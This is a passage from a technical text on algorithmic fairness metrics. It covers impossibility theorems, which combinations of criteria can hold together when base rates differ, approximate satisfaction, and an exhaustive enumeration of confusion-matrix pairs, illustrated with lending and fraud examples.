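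These limits assume that the FPR is large compared with the base rate. Designers of systems for rare outcomes often try to avoid such a high FPR, because it makes most positive predictions wrong. According to *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024), the PPV is often very low when positives are rare unless the cut-off is very high, which makes the TPR small. Suppose a fraud detector has an FPR of 0.001 in each of two groups, 0.1% of transactions in each group are fraudulent, and the TPRs are 0.90 and 0.50. The detector flags 0.19% of transactions in the first group and 0.15% in the second. The gap is tiny, as the limit predicts, but the detector flags the first group about 1.27 times as often, entirely because of the difference in TPRs. Statistical parity and predictive equality are therefore not equivalent here when groups are compared by ratio.

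### The perfect classifier

A classifier that makes no mistakes has TPR, PPV, NPV and accuracy equal to 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so it meets five of the six criteria whatever the base rates are. Its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate, so it fails statistical parity by the base-rate gap, which is 0.17 in the loan example. Garg and colleagues observe that statistical parity therefore rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola likewise note that a perfect score in that case satisfies separation and sufficiency but not independence.

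When base rates differ, the only classifier besides the perfect one that meets the same five criteria is wrong about everyone. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, accuracy equality requires TPR = TNR, because accuracy is an average of those two rates weighted by the group's base rate. Predictive parity requires either the TPR or the FPR to be zero, since otherwise the different base rates would produce different PPVs. If the FPR is zero, the TNR is 1, so the TPR is also 1 and the classifier is perfect. If the TPR is zero, the TNR is also zero and every prediction is wrong. Both predictive values are then 0 in each group, which satisfies the two parities. Because equal rates can still be poor, an audit should report the rates themselves along with the gaps.

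*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reaches a similar result for scores. It generalises false positive and false negative rates to scores and plots one against the other. Each group's calibrated classifiers form a line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Lines for different base rates meet only at the origin, where both error rates are zero.

A nearly perfect classifier comes close to meeting the same five criteria, unless the outcome is rare. With a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01 in both loan groups, the accuracy gap is zero and the gaps in PPV and NPV are at most 0.01, but the selection-rate gap is 0.16. If the outcome is rare, one group's PPV can be nearly twice the other's at the same error rates, as the earlier fraud example implies.

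When base rates differ, a lender with a perfect model can reach statistical parity only by making errors. In each group, the selection rate minus the base rate equals (FP − FN)/n, and the absolute value of this difference cannot exceed the error rate, (FP + FN)/n. So if two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Bargh and colleagues cite an earlier theorem to the same effect, that a classifier with statistical parity must make a large error on at least one group when base rates differ.

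In the loan example, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.17. The lender could reach that minimum by rejecting 10 orange applicants who would repay, so that it approves half of each group. Predictive equality and predictive parity would still hold, because the lender would still approve no one who would default. Equal opportunity, negative predictive parity and accuracy equality would fail. The TPR would be 0.75 for the orange group and 1 for the other group.

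## Proofs of what can hold together when base rates differ

When two groups have different base rates, no classifier can meet all six criteria. Any two can hold together, but adding a third almost always forces some rate to a particular value, such as zero or one half. Two theorems from 2016 and 2017 made this conflict famous, and the same algebra shows when each pair or set of three criteria can hold together.

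### The two impossibility theorems

Chouldechova proved in 2017 that equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity generally cannot hold together when base rates differ. The proof uses an identity that gives a group's false positive rate (FPR) in terms of its base rate, positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR). If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their FPRs must be proportional to their base-rate odds.

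Suppose a lender assesses two groups of 700 applicants. Half of the first group would repay and 30% of the second would. The model has a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.6 in both groups, which leaves only one possible set of counts:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, base rate 0.5 | 210 | 140 | 90 | 260 | 90/350 = 0.26 |
| Second group, base rate 0.3 | 126 | 84 | 54 | 436 | 54/490 = 0.11 |

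Someone who would default is 2.3 times as likely to get a loan in the first group as in the second. The lender can equalise the FPRs only by giving up equal PPVs or equal TPRs. If it raises the second group's FPR to 0.26 and keeps the TPR at 0.6, that group's PPV drops from 0.7 to 0.5. If it lowers the first group's FPR to 0.11 and keeps the PPV at 0.7, that group's TPR drops from 0.6 to 0.26.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual two exceptions to the theorem, equal base rates and a perfect predictor. Kim and colleagues show more exactly that the three criteria can hold together only if base rates are equal, there are no true positives, or there are no false positives. Having no false positives is a much weaker condition than perfect prediction. A cautious lender might approve 20% of the people who would repay in each group and nobody who would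 default. Its decisions would have a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so all three criteria would hold, although it would turn away most of the applicants who would repay.

The other theorem concerns scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first is calibration within groups, which means that among people in a group with a score of 0.7, 70% are actually positive, and likewise for every other score. The second is balance for the positive class, which means that actual positives have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, means the same for actual negatives.

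A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of actual positives and y that of actual negatives, both the same in the two groups because of balance. Then in each group

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives two equations, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3. Their only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Since scores must lie between 0 and 1, every actual positive must have a score of 1 and every actual negative a score of 0.

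If the only scores are 0 and 1, the two balance conditions become equalized odds. Kim and colleagues also study a classifier that attaches one calibrated score to its positive predictions and a lower one to its negative predictions. They find that when base rates differ, calibration and just one of the other two conditions are enough to cause a conflict. Calibration and equal opportunity together require the lower score to be 0, so nobody the lender rejects would repay. Calibration and predictive equality require the higher score to be 1, so nobody it approves would default.

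Both theorems apply to a single output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates for the decisions made from them. Apart from the exceptions above, the decisions still have unequal PPVs, so the method helps only if people wanted predictive parity in order to get calibrated scores.

The theorems also take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people whose behaviour depends partly on the classifier, so its rules change the base rates. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then hold together, because the rules can bring the groups to the same base rate. But if good behaviour is systematically harder for one group, this requires a larger difference for that group between the consequences of a positive and a negative classification.

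### What each pair costs

Defrance and De Bie prove that every pair of the six criteria can hold over a range of unequal base rates. The trade-off is in the rates that the pair does not constrain. The next table shows the rates that the second group would need for each pair if the first group of 700 keeps its TPR of 0.60, FPR of 0.26 and PPV of 0.70.

| Pair | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
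| Statistical parity, predictive equality | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Statistical parity, predictive parity | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Statistical parity, negative predictive parity | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Statistical parity, accuracy equality | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Equal opportunity, negative predictive parity | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
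| Equal opportunity, accuracy equality | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Predictive equality, negative predictive parity | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Predictive equality, accuracy equality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Predictive equality, predictive parity | Out of reach | | |
| Predictive parity, negative predictive parity | Out of reach | | |
| Predictive parity, accuracy equality | Out of reach | | |
| Negative predictive parity, accuracy equality | Out of reach | | |

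Some pairs of criteria are easy to satisfy together. For example, satisfying both equal opportunity and accuracy equality raises the second group's FPR only from 0.26 to 0.30. Satisfying both statistical parity and predictive parity is much harder, because the lender would have to identify every person in the second group who would repay.

Under the three pairs that combine negative predictive parity with statistical parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality, the model does worse than random guessing for the second group, where its TPR is below its FPR. Negative predictive parity requires the second group to match the first group's negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.65. But 70% of the second group would default, so random rejections there would be right 70% of the time.

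The last four pairs are possible only if the first group's rates change too. Predictive equality with predictive parity would require a TPR of 1.4 in the second group, so the lender has to lower the first group's TPR instead, as in the earlier calculation. For the two predictive parities, the selection rates must satisfy

ΔSR = Δp/(PPV + NPV − 1)

For a classifier that is better than guessing but imperfect, the denominator is between 0 and 1, so making predictions equally reliable in both groups (equal PPV and NPV) requires a larger gap in selection rates than in base rates. With a PPV of 0.7 and an NPV of 0.8 in both groups, the lender approves 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, which is twice the gap in base rates. The TPRs are 0.84 and 0.47.

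Garg and colleagues similarly conclude that equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible, but they advise checking the resulting FPR gap first, since a large difference in base rates may make it unacceptable.

### All twenty sets of three

The six criteria form 20 sets of three. Defrance and De Bie tabulate these sets along with those that contain treatment equality, but their printed table repeats two entries and omits two others, including the set of statistical parity, predictive equality and accuracy equality. The conditions below follow directly from the formulas for the rates and apply when base rates differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1.

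| Three criteria | What they need |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality | TPR = FPR |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, accuracy equality | TPR = TNR |
| Predictive parity, negative predictive parity, accuracy equality | PPV = NPV |
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity, accuracy equality | TPR = 1/2 |
| Statistical parity, predictive equality, accuracy equality | FPR = 1/2 |
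| Statistical parity, predictive parity, negative predictive parity | Equal base rates |
| Statistical parity, predictive parity, accuracy equality | Equal base rates |
| Statistical parity, negative predictive parity, accuracy equality | Equal base rates |
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity | TPR = 0 |
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity, negative predictive parity | TPR = 1 |
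| Statistical parity, predictive equality, predictive parity | FPR = 0 |
| Statistical parity, predictive equality, negative predictive parity | FPR = 1 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, predictive parity | TPR = 0 or FPR = 0 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, negative predictive parity | TPR = 1 or FPR = 1 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, negative predictive parity | TPR = 0 or TPR = 1 |
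| Predictive equality, predictive parity, negative predictive parity | FPR = 0 or FPR = 1 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, accuracy equality | TPR = 0, or no errors |
| Equal opportunity, negative predictive parity, accuracy equality | TPR = 1, or every prediction wrong |
| Predictive equality, predictive parity, accuracy equality | FPR = 0, or every prediction wrong |
| Predictive equality, negative predictive parity, accuracy equality | FPR = 1, or no errors |

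In the top two rows, equalized odds gives both groups the same TPR and FPR, so the selection-rate gap is (TPR − FPR) × Δp and the accuracy gap is (TPR − TNR) × Δp. Since Δp is not zero, selection rates are equal only if TPR = FPR, and accuracies are equal only if TPR = TNR. In the third row, both groups have the same PPV and NPV, so the accuracy gap is (PPV − NPV) × ΔSR. The selection rates must differ because the base rates do, so accuracies are equal only if PPV = NPV.

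The two rows with a rate of 1/2 come from adding and subtracting the formulas for the selection rate and accuracy:

SR + Accuracy = 1 + p × (2TPR − 1)

SR − Accuracy = (1 − p) × (2FPR − 1)

When statistical parity and accuracy equality hold, the two groups have the same selection rate and the same accuracy, so the sum and difference of these two quantities are also the same in both groups. For a group with base rate p, the selection rate plus the accuracy equals 1 + p(2·TPR − 1), and the selection rate minus the accuracy equals (1 − p)(2·FPR − 1). Because the base rates differ, adding equal opportunity forces the TPR to be 1/2 in both groups, and adding predictive equality forces the FPR to be 1/2 in both groups.

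Three combinations of criteria can never hold when base rates differ. The first is the selection rate and the two predictive values. These determine the base rate, through p = SR × PPV + (1 − SR) × (1 − NPV), so groups that share all three have the same base rate. The other two combinations replace one of the predictive values with accuracy. They also determine the base rate, because accuracy, the selection rate and one predictive value determine the other predictive value.

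The remaining twelve sets all require an empty cell or an extreme classifier. An empty cell makes two criteria hold automatically. If nobody who would default gets a loan, the FPR is 0 and the PPV is 1 in every group, so predictive equality and predictive parity hold, and the lender can also satisfy any one of the other four criteria. If everyone who would repay gets a loan, equal opportunity and negative predictive parity hold in the same way. A TPR of 0 in every group makes equal opportunity and predictive parity hold, and an FPR of 1 in every group does the same for predictive equality and negative predictive parity, but no lender would want either.

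When no cell of the confusion matrix is empty, the sets that include accuracy equality fail for a different reason. If equal opportunity and predictive parity hold, each group's false negatives and false positives, as shares of the group, are both proportional to its base rate, and so is its total error rate. Since the base rates differ, the error rates can be equal, as accuracy equality requires, only if both are zero. In the lending example, they are 0.33 and 0.20, the same 5 to 3 ratio as the base rates.

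When base rates differ, no four of the criteria can hold together except in special cases. A coin toss, with a TPR and an FPR of 1/2, meets every criterion except the two predictive parities, and a perfect classifier meets every criterion except statistical parity.

### What counts as possible

Defrance and De Bie call a set of criteria possible if every cell of both confusion matrices can still vary over a range of values, for a range of pairs of base rates. They also include treatment equality among their criteria. They find 12 maximal sets, which are possible sets that would stop being possible if any other criterion were added. Seven are pairs and five are sets of three. Without treatment equality, there are 10 maximal sets: the sets in the top three rows of the table and seven pairs that none of those sets contains.

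The set with PPV = NPV can hold for any two base rates strictly between 0 and 1, although the paper, which solved it numerically, reports that it works for many base rates but not all. The shared predictive value only has to be higher than each base rate and each base rate's complement. Even base rates of 0.95 and 0.05 work if both predictive values are 0.96. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, predictive values of 0.8 are enough. Accuracy is then also 0.8 in both groups, but the TPRs are 0.80 and 0.44.

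The most disputed entry is statistical parity with equalized odds, which requires TPR = FPR. Such a model approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, so its prediction carries no information about the outcome. Bargh and colleagues give a mortgage example with 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did. The model preselects 30% of both good and bad applicants in each group. Both criteria hold, but the bank could have done as well by choosing applicants at random. Among those preselected, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay, the same shares as among all applicants in each group. Garg and colleagues accept that the combination is mathematically possible but call it "not particularly useful".

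The definition used by Defrance and De Bie does not measure usefulness, and it can rule out a combination of criteria that a useful model satisfies. It counts statistical parity, equal opportunity and accuracy equality as impossible together because they force the TPR to be exactly 1/2, which fixes two cells of each group's confusion matrix. But with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a TPR of 0.5 in both groups, and FPRs of 0.20 and 0.29, the lender approves about 35% of each group and classifies about 65% of each correctly. This model does better than guessing in both groups, which no model with TPR = FPR can do.

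Once the base rates are given, the lender has four rates to choose, a TPR and an FPR for each group. Three criteria normally leave one choice open, and they do so in both sets. That choice changes every cell of the confusion matrix when TPR = FPR, but only the false positives and true negatives when TPR = 1/2. It is reasonable to exclude the set with TPR = 1/2, because few lenders would want to miss exactly half of their good applicants, but this is a judgement about what people want from a model.

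Kim and colleagues use a looser test for criteria that are linear in the counts, and call a set compatible if its equations have any solution. By this test, statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and accuracy equality are compatible, because the coin toss satisfies all four. Readers told that a set of criteria is "possible" therefore need to know which test was used and what classifier passes it.

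The algebra assumes that the lender can choose any TPR and FPR, but real data limit how well any model can separate the two classes, so even a useful confusion matrix may be unachievable in practice. *No-Free-Fairness* proves that requiring equal accuracy alone makes one group's limit apply to the other. For example, if the best possible model still errs on 30% of one group, the error rate in the other group must also be at least 30%, however easy its members are to classify.

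### Linear and quadratic criteria

The FACT (fairness-confusion tensor) framework of Kim and colleagues treats the question of which criteria can hold together as a problem in geometry. It puts the four confusion matrix counts from each of the two groups into one vector and divides each count by the size of the dataset. The data fix each group's size and number of actual positives, so only some vectors are valid. Each criterion is an equation the vector must satisfy.

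Statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality give linear equations, because their denominators are fixed by the data. With M for a group's number of actual positives, equal opportunity is

M₂ × TP₁ − M₁ × TP₂ = 0

Accuracy equality is linear for the same reason. The denominators of the two predictive values depend on how many people the classifier selects, so predictive parity multiplies one unknown by another and is quadratic:

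TP₁ × FP₂ − TP₂ × FP₁ = 0

The difference matters when someone combines classifiers. If two classifiers meet a linear criterion, a lender who tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between them will also meet it. Predictive parity may not hold under the same procedure. Suppose classifier A approves 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, and 90% of its approvals are correct in both groups. Classifier B approves 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, and 50% of its approvals are correct in both groups. Each classifier meets predictive parity, but the coin toss gives PPVs of 0.58 for the first group and 0.82 for the second, because most approvals in the first group come from B and most in the second come from A.

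Linear criteria are also easier to optimise. Kim and colleagues look for the vector that minimises the squared error rate plus a penalty for violating the criteria. As the penalty grows without limit, the problem becomes a set of linear equations, and the criteria are compatible exactly when those equations have a solution. Increasing the penalty step by step also shows how much accuracy is lost at each degree of fairness. When they did this for statistical parity and equalized odds together, adding balance for the positive class had no further effect on accuracy. This is expected from the algebra, since a classifier whose predictions carry no information already gives actual positives the same average score in both groups.

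*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) gives a practical way to handle the predictive values. Predictive parity becomes linear once the shared PPV is fixed. At a target of 0.7, for example, it requires 0.3 × TP = 0.7 × FP in each group. The method tries a range of targets, solves a linear problem for each and keeps the best solution.

### Why no finite list certifies fairness

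The Pokémon theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola concerns whether meeting a set of fairness criteria proves that a model is fair, unlike the impossibility theorems, which concern criteria that clash. For example, two groups could each have high incomes for half of their members and degrees for half, with the same people having both in the first group and nobody having both in the second. Comparing average incomes and the share of graduates shows no difference between the groups, but a lender who approves only graduates with high incomes accepts half of the first group and none of the second.

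The theorem generalises this. In the simplest version, a criterion is any function of a person's features whose average should be the same in both groups. For statistical parity, the function is 1 for people the model approves and 0 for everyone else. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the two groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds when its direction is perpendicular to the difference vector. If the groups' data differ at all, this vector is not zero, so a criterion that points along it must fail. That criterion is also perpendicular to every criterion on the list, so checking the list could not reveal the failure.

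The proof requires a method that represents different data distributions as different vectors, which common methods do. Related versions of the proof cover criteria that compare people with the same outcome, such as equal opportunity, and criteria that are ratios, such as predictive parity. Allowing tolerances does not help much either. If each of m criteria may be off by ε, some difference remains undetected whenever the difference vector is longer than √m × ε.

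The theorem gives good reason to distrust a claim that a model is fair because it passed a list of tests, but it does not show that every such model treats someone unfairly. First, the remaining difference can be tiny. In data from COMPAS, the recidivism score, it became too small to measure after only two criteria, although these were the two directions in which the data varied most, not criteria that anyone uses in practice. Second, under the theorem, any difference in averages is a violation. If one group is older than the other, the criterion "equal average age" fails, whether or not the model treats anyone unfairly.

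Matsui Smola and Smola also connect the theorem to the older ones. A list has to be infinite to rule out every hidden difference in a score, and such a list amounts to independence, separation or sufficiency. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both independence and separation contains no information about the outcome, a score that satisfies both separation and sufficiency must contain perfect information about it, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. For binary predictions, the same three results follow from the table of triples.

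### Approximate satisfaction

All of these results require exact equality, which real systems rarely achieve and auditors rarely demand. Bell and colleagues therefore ask what becomes possible when two groups' rates may differ by a small tolerance, γ. They begin with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. Exact equality of all three requires TPR = TNR. With a tolerance, the requirement loosens to

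|TPR − TNR| ≤ 2γ/|Δp|

This follows from splitting the accuracy gap into two parts. The part due to the base-rate gap is (TPR − TNR) × Δp, and the part due to unequal error rates is at most γ. The total may not exceed γ either, so the base-rate part can be at most 2γ in absolute value. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and a tolerance γ of 0.05, the TPR and TNR may therefore differ by as much as 0.5. Bell and colleagues calculate that the share of all combinations of the two error rates that meet this condition is 4γ/Δp − 4γ²/Δp², which is 75% here. The formula is valid only up to a tolerance of half the base-rate gap, where the share reaches 100%.

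Matsui Smola and Smola prove a bound of the same form for statistical parity with equalized odds. If no gap exceeds γ, then |TPR − FPR| is at most 2γ/|Δp|, which is again 0.5 with the same numbers. A lender can reach this limit with TPRs of 0.70 and 0.75 and FPRs of 0.20 and 0.25, which produce selection rates of 0.45 and 0.40. A fairly good model can therefore meet these criteria to within five percentage points, although only a useless model can meet them exactly. But the lender's model has PPVs of 0.78 and 0.56, so it badly violates predictive parity.

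Chouldechova's three criteria are harder to analyse because predictive parity is not linear. Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the solutions on a grid where each rate is a multiple of 0.01. The number of solutions over all pairs of base rates rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.05, they found many solutions for base rates up to 20 points apart, and the most where both were near one half. There were also more solutions at high PPVs (10,007 in the top quarter of the range) than at low ones (7,554 in the bottom quarter).

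The lending example shows the effect of a high PPV. With a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.6 in the first group, a tolerance of 0.05 is not enough. Even if the second group's PPV drops to 0.65 and its TPR rises to 0.65, its FPR is 0.15, still 0.11 below the first group's. The smallest tolerance that works is about 0.08. If the PPVs are 0.85 and 0.80 instead, with TPRs of 0.60 and 0.65, the FPRs are 0.11 and 0.07 and the model passes. The gap is small because false positives are rare in both groups, but a defaulter in the first group is still 1.5 times as likely to get a loan as one in the second, which would not satisfy an auditor who compares ratios.

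Bell and colleagues note that selecting fewer people raises the PPV of a well-calibrated classifier, so a lender with few loans to give may find the three criteria easier to meet. The criteria are harder to meet across subgroups defined by two characteristics at once, such as race and sex, because the subgroups' base rates differ by at least as much as those of the larger groups.

These findings do not contradict the 2016 theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version, in which conditions that nearly hold imply that base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But if the conditions may be off by ε, base rates count as clearly different in the proof only when they are more than √ε apart. For ε = 0.05, that threshold is 0.22, which is larger than the gap in the lending example.

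Finding a solution on a grid also does not show that a trained model can achieve it. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for a set of people whose selection would satisfy the criteria, and reasoned that some function must exist that picks exactly those people. Jiang and Dobriban object that this assumes a classifier can assign any combination of labels to the test set. A lender does not know in advance who will repay, and cannot control so precisely which errors a model trained on past applicants will make.

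Jiang and Dobriban instead trained a neural network and adjusted its decisions to bring the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV down to 0.05. They used COMPAS data with two groups and US census income data with five groups, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Income, before | Income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
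| Selection-rate gap | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| TPR gap | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| FPR gap | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PPV gap | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| NPV gap | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The method came close to satisfying four criteria that cannot all hold exactly, but accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. Most of this loss was unavoidable, since even an ideal adjustment made with knowledge of the test outcomes reached accuracies of only 0.62 and 0.69. The PPV gap stayed slightly above the target on average, and the NPV gap, which the method did not limit, grew much larger in both datasets.

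When they tried to limit that gap too, a tolerance of 0.05 often left no solution. They then dropped statistical parity and predictive equality and raised the tolerance to 0.10 for equal opportunity and the two predictive parities. On the income data, the TPR and PPV gaps fell from 0.25 and 0.23 to about 0.11, while the NPV gap rose from 0.08 to about 0.11. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57. The largest difference in selection rates between any two groups doubled from 0.24 to 0.48, and the largest difference in FPRs rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

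## A count of every possible confusion matrix

The proofs show which criteria can hold together, but not how often a criterion holds or how large its gaps tend to be. To find out, Brzezinski and colleagues listed all 553,270,671 pairs of confusion matrices that two groups totalling 56 people could produce. They calculated the gap on each of the six criteria for every pair and plotted how often each value occurs. The count uses no classifier or dataset, so any pattern in it comes from the definitions of the criteria.

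### How the count works

Each pair of matrices distributes 56 people among eight cells, four per group. Brzezinski and colleagues chose 56 because it is divisible by eight and because the full list of pairs fitted into 32 GB of memory. Generating the list took 82 minutes. They treated every pair as equally likely.

They then sorted the pairs by two ratios. The imbalance ratio is the share of all 56 people who are actually positive, and the group ratio is the share who belong to the protected group, which the criteria are meant to protect from discrimination. Each ratio takes the values 1/28, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 27/28, which makes 25 histograms per criterion. The imbalance ratio covers both groups together, so the groups in a single histogram can have different base rates.

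Some of the histograms are based on far fewer cases than readers might expect from the headline number. There are 809,999 pairs when both ratios are 1/2, but only 1,074 when both are 1/28, which leaves two actual positives and two protected people.

### A case small enough to count by hand

If two groups each have four people, two of whom are actual positives, a classifier can produce zero, one or two true positives and zero, one or two false positives in each group. Each group therefore has nine possible confusion matrices, which makes 81 possible pairs.

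In those nine matrices, the classifier selects zero, one, two, three or four people in 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 cases, respectively. The two groups therefore have the same selection rate in 1² + 2² + 3² + 2² + 1² = 19 of the 81 pairs. The number of correct predictions has the same distribution, so accuracy is also equal in 19 pairs. The true positive rate (TPR) can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and each value occurs in three of the nine matrices. TPRs are therefore equal in 3 × 3² = 27 pairs, and the same calculation gives 27 for the false positive rate (FPR).

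| Gap | −1 | −3/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy equality | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Predictive equality | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

Equal opportunity has more gaps of zero than statistical parity, but also more gaps of the maximum size (18 pairs against 2). Both differences arise because a rate based on two people can take fewer values than a rate based on four.

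Predictive parity has a zero gap in 14 pairs. In another 17, it is undefined because the classifier selects nobody in at least one group. The counts are the same for negative predictive parity.

The 81 pairs cover only even splits of the four actual positives. The full count for eight people also includes uneven splits, such as three in one group and one in the other, for a total of 259 pairs. Statistical parity and accuracy equality each have a zero gap in 57 of these.

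### Why some of the distributions match

Brzezinski and colleagues found the same pattern at full scale. Statistical parity has the same distribution as accuracy equality in all 25 histograms. Predictive equality has the same distribution as equal opportunity when the imbalance ratio is reversed, so its histogram at a ratio of 1/4 matches the equal opportunity histogram at 3/4. Negative predictive parity is related to predictive parity in the same way.

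These matches must occur because swapping two cells in every matrix turns each one into another matrix on the list, so the swap only reorders the list. The important question is whether each new matrix belongs to the same histogram.

Swapping the false positives and true negatives in each confusion matrix turns accuracy into the selection rate. The swap keeps every pair of matrices in its original histogram, so the criteria based on these two rates must have the same distribution.

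Swapping the class labels keeps the group sizes but turns actual positives into actual negatives and vice versa, which moves every pair to the histogram with the opposite imbalance ratio. In the hand count, if each group of four has only one actual positive, there are 64 pairs. The gap is zero in 32 of them for equal opportunity and in 16 for predictive equality. With three actual positives in each group, it is zero in 16 for equal opportunity and in 32 for predictive equality.

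Swapping truth and prediction turns equal opportunity into predictive parity, but the two criteria have different histograms. The swap changes how many people are actually positive, from 40 to 36 for the orange group in the loan example, so it scatters the pairs from one histogram over many others. If Brzezinski and colleagues had sorted the pairs by the share of people predicted positive, predictive parity would have had the distributions that equal opportunity has now. When all the imbalance ratios are pooled, equal opportunity, predictive equality and the two predictive parities have the same distribution for given group sizes.

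Reversing every prediction explains the histograms' shapes. Each pair stays in the same histogram, but its gaps in selection rate, accuracy, TPR and FPR change sign, so the distributions of those four gaps must be symmetric around zero. The gaps in positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV) also change sign, but they swap with each other too, so neither distribution has to be symmetric by itself.

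The smallest example of a lopsided distribution has one protected person, three others and a single actual positive among the four. Predictive parity is defined in 8 of the 20 possible pairs of confusion matrices. The gap, protected minus unprotected, is 1 in three of them, 0 in two, and −1, −1/2 and −1/3 in one each. With three actual positives instead of one, each nonzero gap changes sign.

### The eight properties

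Brzezinski and colleagues summarise the histograms by checking each criterion for eight properties. The two criteria in each pair below get the same results, except in the last row, where their results mirror each other.

| Property | Statistical parity and accuracy equality | Equal opportunity and predictive equality | Predictive parity and negative predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity to imbalance ratio: same distribution at every ratio | No | No | No |
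| Immunity to group ratio: same distribution at every ratio | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Resolution stability: many different gap values at every ratio | Yes | No | No |
| Fairness symmetry: distribution symmetric around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imbalance-ratio symmetry: same distribution at, say, 1/4 and 3/4 | Yes | No | No |
| Group-ratio symmetry: the same for the group ratio | Yes | Yes | No |
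| Perfect-fairness stability: chance of a zero gap nearly constant | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | Only if a group is empty | At extreme group ratios, and with few actual positives (equal opportunity) or few actual negatives (predictive equality) | At extreme group ratios |

Fairness symmetry and group-ratio symmetry are the same property. Swapping the protected and unprotected labels reverses the group ratio and the sign of every gap. A distribution is therefore the same at opposite group ratios exactly when it is symmetric around zero, so the two rows must match.

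The predictive parities fail the symmetry tests only when the two groups differ in size and the numbers of actual positives and actual negatives also differ. Otherwise, their distributions are symmetric around zero.

Immunity to the group ratio is approximate. When the protected group has two people, its TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so the gaps cannot be distributed quite as they are when each group has 28 people.

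From these results, Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that statistical parity and accuracy equality are the most reliable criteria for imbalanced datasets, and that the predictive parities are mainly suited to data with fairly balanced classes and groups. "Reliable" here means that the distribution of gaps is stable, which is not always an advantage. When few people are actually positive, the selection rate and accuracy are stable partly because those people hardly affect them. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1% of people, an auditor who chose statistical parity for its stability would have missed a TPR gap of 0.60.

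### Zero gaps and undefined values

The paper presents the chance of a zero gap as a set of curves. The same counting rules give exact figures for two groups of 28:

| Criterion | 2 of 56 actually positive | 28 of 56 | 54 of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, zero gap | 3.5% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy equality, zero gap | 3.5% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Equal opportunity, zero gap | 20.0% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
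| Equal opportunity, undefined | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Predictive equality, zero gap | 1.7% | 2.2% | 20.0% |
| Predictive equality, undefined | 0% | 0.2% | 60.0% |
| Predictive parity, zero gap | 28.2% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Predictive parity, undefined | 4.2% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Negative predictive parity, zero gap | 28.2% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Negative predictive parity, undefined | 4.2% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

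Equal opportunity is undefined in 60% of the pairs with two actual positives, because both positives are in the same group. In the other 40%, each group has one actual positive, and the gap is zero in half of these pairs.

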